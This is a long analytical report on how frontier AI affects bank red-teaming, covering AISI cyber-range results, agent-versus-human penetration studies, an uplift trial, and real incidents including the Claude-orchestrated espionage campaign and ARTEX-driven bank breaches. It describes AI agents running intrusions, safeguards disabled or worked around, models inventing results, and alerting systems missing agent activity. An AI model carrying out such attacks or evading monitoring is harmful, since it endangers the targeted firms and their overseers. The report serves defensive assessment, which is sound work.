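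They want boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not only that the design is sound. Exposure management provides little of that assurance. It can reveal that a supplier's remote-access account has no second password check, but it can't show whether anyone would notice a stranger using the account at two in the morning, which a live test can.

The practices are not binding, and the regulators kept them out of the formal consultation on cyber guidance that they opened the same day. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reported that the draft guidance adds no new requirements and is most relevant to banks, building societies and insurers. Neither text therefore obliges a firm to take a different kind of live test. Such a change would come from the Bank's separate update of CBEST.

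In the Bank and FCA survey, 64% of respondents said frontier AI had increased management attention to vulnerability management and patching more than to any other area.

### Red teams that use AI

In July, Simpson (2026) reported that 69% of testing providers used AI and 76% had increased their use over the past year. Research by CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, found that testers used AI mainly for reconnaissance, analysis and reporting, and relied on people for the riskier stages (Simpson, March 2026). A bank's next red team may therefore be faster than its last one, even if the scenario stays the same.

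An AI-run red team would go further and let an agent choose and carry out the attack. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on itself. Over two weeks, its staff attacked a separate copy of the institute's research platform that had the same defences but no real data or users. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

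The staff tried three methods: having a model review the source code, releasing an autonomous agent into the copy, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The second and third methods both uncovered a mistake in how the platform separated its users. Exploiting it took five linked steps, which the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

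One model found the attack for under £150 in computing costs, and the whole project used less than £1,000. For comparison, automated flaw-finding in a 2025 competition cost an average of about $152 per task, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber-security service. These figures exclude the cost of the people who set up the work and check the results, so they are not the price of a red team.

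In the institute's project, people were the larger expense. Reviewing source code was the easiest method to start, but it produced so many doubtful or overstated reports that it took the most human time overall. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes the same bottleneck in other departments' work, where agents generate possible findings far faster than people can validate them.

Wider coverage therefore helps only until it produces more findings than a bank can check. An agent could examine every server the payments bank owns, while a human team would pick the most promising ones. If the agent returned 900 possible flaws and each took a specialist an hour to check, one specialist would need about six months to check them all.

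The institute's exercise also shows how well monitoring might detect a fast agent. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take over credentials and some unexpected traffic. The agent did not have to break in from outside or deceive staff, so the exercise is better evidence about weaknesses inside a network than about a complete attack on a bank.

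Firms have begun to share information about such work in a forum that the Bank of England set up in July. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes the forum's members as systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures in UK-headquartered groups. The Bank publishes the main themes of their discussions in articles that do not set new regulatory expectations.

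The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* is about the "harness", meaning the tools, permissions and checks that surround a model. It suggests combining red-team skills with software engineering and knowledge of AI. A bank that used an agent for testing would still need most of its testers.

### Results that vary between runs

The most appealing advantage of an AI tester is that its tests can be repeated. A human team can't repeat a test cleanly, because its members remember the route. After making repairs, a bank can start a fresh copy of an agent, give it the same instructions and see whether it still gets through.

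The UK regulators warned in November that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat the same assessment. Suppose an agent reaches the payment platform in 30% of its runs. A bank that ran it once would have a 70% chance of a clean result. If the runs were independent, a bank that ran it five times would still have about a 17% chance of getting only clean results.

Comparisons before and after repairs need even more runs. If the agent succeeded in 6 of 20 runs before the repairs and 2 of 20 afterwards, that would be weak evidence that the bank had become safer. With eight successes in total, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the repairs had achieved nothing. Forty runs may be feasible on a copy of the bank's systems, but on working systems every run carries some risk, and defenders who catch the first few will recognise the rest.

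The bank also has to keep the model, its instructions and its tools the same in both rounds. If the developer replaces the model between rounds, a better result may reflect a weaker attacker.

### Damage, secrecy and confidential data

The Bank's forum article treats the use of AI on live networks as higher-risk. Even an agent that only tries three common passwords on each of 10,000 staff accounts might lock thousands of people out of their computers, including those who release payments. Healy (2026), in *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services*, explained that a firm can pause a live test if it fears damage to a system, but that safeguard works less well if the lockout takes ten seconds.

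Firms told the FCA that they limit models' permissions and require human approval for riskier actions. These approvals slow the agent, as in the payments bank's scenario-X. A compromise is to let the agent find an attack route on a copy of the bank's systems, then have people follow it on the live network. The bank would get the agent's coverage with much less danger, but it would not learn whether its staff could stop an intruder moving at the agent's speed. It would also need an accurate copy, which may be expensive for a bank with decades of old software.

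Using an AI agent also makes the test harder to keep secret. The company that runs the model may see that someone is attacking a named bank, and its misuse filters might stop the attack halfway. Inside the bank, the agent could create unusual traffic by constantly exchanging data with an outside model. If defenders detected the test from that traffic, the bank would need to know whether a criminal's agent would produce the same traffic.

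The exchanged data could include passwords, network plans and a list of the bank's unrepaired flaws. Security Arsenal warned that pasting stolen credentials into a consumer chatbot could count as a reportable data breach, even during an authorised test. Kucinic wrote in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* that Packetlabs, a testing company, processes data only in regions the client has approved, does not allow outside models to be trained on it and avoids consumer AI services. If no suitable service is available, its testers do the work by hand.

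That may not be enough for some banks. In its letter, AFME described information about vulnerabilities as firms' most sensitive data and asked the ECB to request only aggregate figures. A bank that is reluctant to give its supervisor a list of flaws presumably won't want to send one to an AI company either. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the attacker would then be somewhat weaker.

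### Accreditation and liability

The rules for live tests base the assessment of testers on people's experience and references, and don't cover AI. CREST came closest to filling this gap in July, when it opened an optional accreditation for companies that use AI in ordinary penetration tests. These tests look for weaknesses without necessarily imitating a particular attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to receive it.

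Kucinic, whose company is one of the ten, explained that qualified testers must keep AI within the agreed scope, control any attack code it generates and validate its findings. The standard excludes fully autonomous offensive AI. An accredited team could therefore use AI to speed up the ransomware scenario, but could not let an agent run unsupervised.

The standard also does not yet cover CBEST-style live tests. CREST lists requirements for AI in threat-led testing and threat intelligence as "coming soon". Its June guidance on such tests for financial firms relies on certified people to reduce the risk to live systems. Until CREST publishes the new requirements, a bank and its regulator would have to agree on their own conditions for an AI tester.

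CREST can discipline companies that break its AI rules, according to Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers*, but this would not compensate anyone for damage. If an agent followed a forgotten connection out of the bank and crashed a supplier's server, the supplier might blame the bank, the testers or the model's developer. DORA requires testers to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, but an insurer could dispute whether an unpredictable action by software counts as either. The parties would be wise to settle liability in their contracts. Making a named tester responsible for every action would help, but it would limit how many agents one team can run.

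### Unequal access to the strongest models

A bank can test only with models that it or its testers can obtain. In The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, Frank Elderson of the ECB's banking supervision arm rejects lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos as an excuse for slow patching. That is fair about patching, but a red team can't be very confident in its imitation of a model it has never used.

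The EU's DORA regulation gives firms no right to use another company's offensive AI tool, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out. The European Commission and the EU's cyber-security agency planned to produce a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how developers could give European organisations access, according to the law firm Linklaters. The blueprint would be guidance, so developers could still refuse.

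The European Systemic Risk Board worries that the leading AI developers are outside the EU and that some financial firms have far fewer resources than others. If a large bank tests with the best model and a small bank uses whatever its supplier offers, the small bank may get a better result despite having weaker defences. Supervisors comparing the two reports could easily draw the wrong conclusion unless the testers recorded which model they used and how much computing power it had.

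The gap matters less for some tasks. The UK government's case study found that, with well-designed tools, many near-frontier models scan code about as well as frontier ones. But scanning code is only one part of an intrusion, and a weaker model might still fail to get from a stolen password to a payment platform.

The strongest model is also not always the right one for a test. A scenario about an ordinary ransomware gang should use a model such a gang could get, which may be a cheap or open-weight one that any bank can download. Access to the strongest models matters more for scenarios about hostile states, which might steal or build better models than a gang could get. Banks without that access can still have human testers work to explicit settings for speed, number of attempts and persistence, but they would have to base the skill setting on other people's reports of what the best models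 can do.

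## How much AI adds to attackers' ability in controlled tests

Banks, testers and regulators know what the strongest models can do mainly from controlled tests by governments, universities and AI developers. In most of these tests, an AI system works alone. The results show how capable an autonomous attacker could be, but they don't directly measure uplift, which is how much more the same attacker can do with AI than without it. A few studies compare AI systems with human professionals, or compare people who have access to AI with people who don't.

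### AI alone on simulated networks

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. Its most cited range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The designers planted weaknesses along the attack route, and nobody defends the network.

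AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Performance rose "log-linearly" with computing, meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) added about the same amount of progress. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens gained a model four steps, going from 10 million to 100 million would gain it about four more. The researchers saw no plateau, so a model's low score may partly reflect the token budget the testers chose.

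The leading models of spring 2026 did much better. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which relied on results from The Last Ones in its July report, pointed out that developers had trained these models mainly to write good code. A model trained specifically to find weaknesses might be better still.

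AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network follows many recommended security practices, and nobody planted a way in. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

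OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. GPT-6 Astra's record could also overstate its ability if any of its unfinished runs stopped because the model was stuck.

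The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Zorz lists AISI's many caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge.

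But some of the simplifications probably made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a large organisation. The CBEST reports show that both help testers get into financial firms. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the agent's results.

Other researchers have used more varied but less realistic tests. A team from Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University automatically built 1,148 multi-stage ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports that more than half of the runs that got past the first machine completed the attack, but between 24.5% and 47.0% did not.

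The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack what it calls a production-grade company network. It scored them from the network's logs rather than the models' own accounts, because models often overstate their results. It concluded that a leading model could carry out a complete attack by itself. Models scored near the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted, but nine frontier models all scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

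Planted flaws can therefore make models look stronger than they are, so it matters that Zero Energy has no planted route. The zero result may not hold for every model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browser and operating system targets without human help.

### How long a task AI can complete

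AISI also measures each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI gets by either timing experts or asking them for an estimate. AISI then runs the models on all the tasks and works out the length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

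This measures difficulty and is a poor guide to how long the AI takes. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that might take an expert about 12 hours.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

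Leaving out any single earlier model keeps the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, close to the original 4.7. Results from METR, a non-profit that studies how AI handles software tasks, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the time horizons are less certain than the direction of the trend.

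AISI's tasks are now largely too easy to measure the best models' time horizons. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with earlier years. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

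An earlier independent analysis, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five sets of tasks to include some that take less than a minute, which help place older, weaker models on the curve. Long tasks are now the ones in short supply, and timing one would mean paying experts to work on it for days.

### AI agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with the kind of people a bank would hire for its red team, a comparison that a range can't provide. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone began with an ordinary student's permissions. The researchers then gave the same job to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS,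 a system they had built that lets several copies of a model work at once under a supervisor. They counted the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the time they asked the professionals to spend.

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, and a tester's total was the sum over all findings:

total = Σ (complexity + severity)

Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. Complexity combined how hard the flaw was to find and how hard it was to exploit. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned no exploitation points and lost a fifth of their value. For example, if a critical flaw is worth 4 points for finding it and 5 for exploiting it, a tester who exploits it gets 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, and one who only confirms it gets 4 − 1 + 8 = 11.

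| Tester | Valid findings | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 4 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a research agent) with GPT-5 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

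The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third if the scoring had counted only complexity.

GPT-5 appears three times in the table, with scores from 19.4 to 53.2, so the software around the model made a large difference. A test scenario that specifies only the model leaves out much of what determines the attacker's skill.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. But the $18 version used only GPT-5 and finished in the middle of the field. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so in late 2025 an attacker apparently could not get a very good agent for much less than the cost of a professional.

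ARTEMIS reported more false findings than the humans and struggled with anything that required a graphical interface. It missed a critical weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that every human had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that its difficulty was in identifying where to look.

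The study's most serious weakness as a guide to banks is that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for useful statistical tests. The models are more than a year old, so today's agents would probably score higher.

### People with and without AI

The most direct evidence on how much AI adds to attackers' ability comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave 157 people of varying skill a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not.

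AI made little clear difference to whether people could finish a whole attack. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices mostly at the beginning, by giving them enough basic knowledge or confidence to keep going.

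A non-significant result in a trial of this size is weak evidence that AI had no effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and chance alone could often produce a gap of up to 22 percentage points between groups of that size. The trial could therefore have missed a real uplift of 18 points. The harder attacks provided even less evidence, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI.

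Safeguards also slowed the participants who had AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A criminal with an unrestricted model would not have lost that time.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that the remaining technical barriers to using AI agents for cyberattacks are falling quickly. It also reports that one model built on the progress another had already made against the same target. If a bank only partly cleans up after one intrusion, the next could therefore be easier.

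Agents make uplift easier to estimate for novices. If a novice could never have broken into Zero Energy alone, and an agent can do it after a single instruction, then the agent's success rate is roughly the novice's uplift. This assumes that the novice can get the model without its safeguards and already has a connection to the network, as the models did in the test. The success rate is a poor measure of uplift for experts, who might have broken in anyway. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results don't show whether an expert using GPT-6.2 Astra would be much more dangerous than the model alone.

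### What the developers report

News reports often credit Claude Mythos Preview with an exploit success rate of over 83%. The figure seems to come from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model. Anthropic reported a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in open-source software. The model receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

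The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a company will succeed. An input that crashes a program may not give an intruder control of it. A real attacker might not have the code or know that the flaw exists, and would still have to reach the program inside the bank undetected.

Developers have been running out of benchmarks that are hard enough for their models. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, another widely used set of security challenges, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The best Cybench score that Lin and colleagues listed in late 2025 was 55%. Gooding reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. That benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A perfect score shows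 that a test has become too easy for a model, but it doesn't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the test.

OpenAI also rates its models against its own safety thresholds, the highest of which is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI now places both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with this.

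*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on "Easy" tasks, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" and from 17% to 39% on "Hard". Neither model solved an "Elite" task. Both did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty are an unreliable guide to where a model will fail. On a separate set of tests that require a complete attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

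These capability scores do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test scenario based on the Zero Energy results therefore assumes an attacker who has defeated the safeguards, stolen the model or obtained an equivalent model that has no safeguards.

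There is less evidence about Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. A test designer can't assume that the two companies' best models are equally good at hacking.

### From a test network to a bank

The table compares the conditions in three of these studies with those an attacker would meet at a large bank.

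| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | ARTEMIS study | A large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | None | Automated protection but no security team | IT staff who let the test continue | A security team and automated tools |
| Penalty for being noticed | None | Automated blocking, but nobody investigated | None in practice | The bank may lock the intruder out |
| State of the network | Small, with planted flaws | Small and well protected, with no planted route | Real, varied and regularly patched | Large, with strong controls alongside old software |
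| Computing | Up to 100 million tokens a run | Median of 73 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | $291 or $944 for 16 hours | As much as the attacker can afford |

In 2026 AISI largely closed one of these gaps by showing that models can find their own way through a well-protected network. Lin and colleagues had already shown that agents can cope with the size and disorder of a real network. No study has yet combined these conditions or added a security team that tries to stop the attack.

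The absence of a security team in these tests could greatly affect the results. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and the bank has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and locking it out. The attacker would finish only about 21% of the time, even if it never made a technical mistake. With a 1% chance at each step, the attacker would finish about 74% of the time. A bank can't determine which of these figures is closer to the truth from a model's success rate on an undefended range.

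The little evidence on how easily AI attackers can be detected is mixed. The NCSC has described the activity of current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But when AISI attacked a copy of its own research platform, a basic alerting system flagged nothing. Both could be true if only firms with good monitoring can detect the noise easily.

An AI attacker's speed may also make up for being easy to detect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the median intruder in 2025 spent 14 days inside a network before being noticed. GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed its median Zero Energy attack more than 20 times in that period. The comparison is rough, because some human intruders wait on purpose and a hurried agent might attract attention sooner.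 Still, a security team that usually takes days to notice an intruder would have little chance of stopping an attack that takes less than a day.

AISI said in spring that it planned to add active defences to its ranges, and RAND also called for tests with active defenders in its work on agents. Live tests could provide similar evidence sooner, since CBEST and TIBER-EU already pit attackers against a bank's real security team.

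The computing gap is easier to judge, because most tests have smaller budgets than a serious attacker could afford. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. AISI found that the newest models benefited most from larger budgets. So its published success rates on older ranges are better read as minimums for those networks than as limits on the models' abilities.

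Without waiting for tests with defenders, the NCSC told organisations that progress in frontier AI had changed the risk calculation for all of them. It did so in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results.

### How soon criminals could have similar models

A criminal who can't get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards may later be able to download an open-weight model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. Once that model is public, its developer can't withdraw it. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

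The lower figure came from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI is less confident in the range comparison because it has few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than their scores.

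A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model made less progress.

In July the gap still looked wide for Kimi K3, a prominent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2% in a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Sovereign by necessity?* cautions that this score rests on a single benchmark. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

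Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with those models within months. Moonshot released it in October and published it for download in November. The company said it had first removed hacking material from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even so, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while the ability of freely available models has risen.

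OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model at some point between March and June 2027, when a CBEST project that began in January 2027 would probably still be under way. By the time of an exercise in December 2027, freely available models would match the best closed models of May to August 2027, which do not exist yet.

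Test designers could specify how far the attacker's AI lags behind the best closed model, instead of naming a particular model. A scenario for an ordinary criminal gang could assume the abilities of the best closed model from six months before the test begins, without safeguards. A scenario for a hostile state could assume no lag. The red team would then fill in the details shortly before testing, using the evaluations available by then.

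The lag could change. Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills seems to have had little effect, but other developers might try harder or stop publishing their best models. A breakthrough by a closed developer could also widen the lag for a while, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in the spring. Designers who plan a year ahead would be wise to recheck the estimate before they settle the attacker's abilities.

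## What attackers have done with AI in real incidents

Attackers already use AI for most stages of an intrusion, though a person has usually chosen the target. The public cases range from espionage in which people closely supervised an AI to a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone. Few of these cases involve financial firms.

### A spying campaign with people in charge

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying operation carried out mostly by its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and financial institutions, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated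 Cyberattack*.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and stepped in for about four to six important decisions in each operation. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was a bank.

Claude also made mistakes that a competent human would probably have avoided. It overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which took up some of the time they had saved.

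Outside security researchers questioned the 80 to 90% figure and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same intruders. Only Anthropic had full records, and it had an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it could catch people who misused them.

The percentage is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. If an operation takes 100 steps and people take 10 of them, the AI has done 90% of the work, but those 10 steps may include every decision about whom to attack and what to steal. An AI that has to wait for people to make those decisions is not quite an autonomous attacker, although it chooses many of the steps in between.

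Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the group had used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated as medium-risk. The campaign stood out because its software let an AI agent link the stages together. A bank that judged the group by its list of techniques would have underestimated it.

In a smaller operation in December 2025, one person used AI coding tools to break into more than 10 Mexican government agencies and steal over 195 million taxpayer records, according to Analytics Drift. Mexico has far fewer people than that, so the total must include companies, duplicates or old entries. Even so, a theft of that size would once have suggested that a team was responsible.

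### Attack tools that choose their own steps

In July 2026 criminals still had reasons not to use AI, such as restricted access to the best models, high costs and old methods that worked well enough. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that these barriers were starting to weaken as open-weight models improved and underground markets sold models with their safeguards removed.

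The same month, developers in China released ARTEX, a free tool meant for security testing. Its user sets a goal, and the tool divides it into steps, carries them out and uses the results to choose the next step. It can work on many targets at once. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. Researchers searched internet records from June to late November and found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels. About 90% first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

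Two skilled Chinese groups have used such tools. Microsoft reported that one of them, Storm-0940, used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, a software supplier. ARTEX's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained powerful cloud privileges less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the second group. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine of them. A success rate below 5% matters much less to a group whose software can try 200 targets at once than to a team that has to work on each one by hand.

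On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

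Reports of breaches also rose sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but a single break-in at a shared supplier can also produce reports from dozens of its customers.

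On 5 December, the FBI publicly warned of AI cyberattack campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the notice says "super intelligence" only because a Trump administration order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The FBI did not name any victims or culprits or say how many attacks there were.

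Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. It did not separate failed attempts from successful break-ins. Like the NCSC, it found that attackers were using the same tactics against the same weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations at once.

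The Hacker News reported that people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in every campaign documented so far. The AI tools used in them therefore come close to an autonomous attacker pursuing a goal set by a human. How close depends on how often the operator intervened, which investigators have rarely been able to establish.

### Intrusions at financial firms

South Korea has the best-documented cases in finance. The first of a series of data leaks at banks including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank came to light on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called it the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

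CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces a group of these attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had left files publicly accessible. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break in, and also asked an AI system for help finding buyers for the stolen data. A person had therefore chosen the country and the industry, written instructions for the AI and tried to make money from the results.

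CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It found details of a possible suspect but could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

The attacker did not need the strongest models. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. None of the three is among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that lead the British government's hacking tests.

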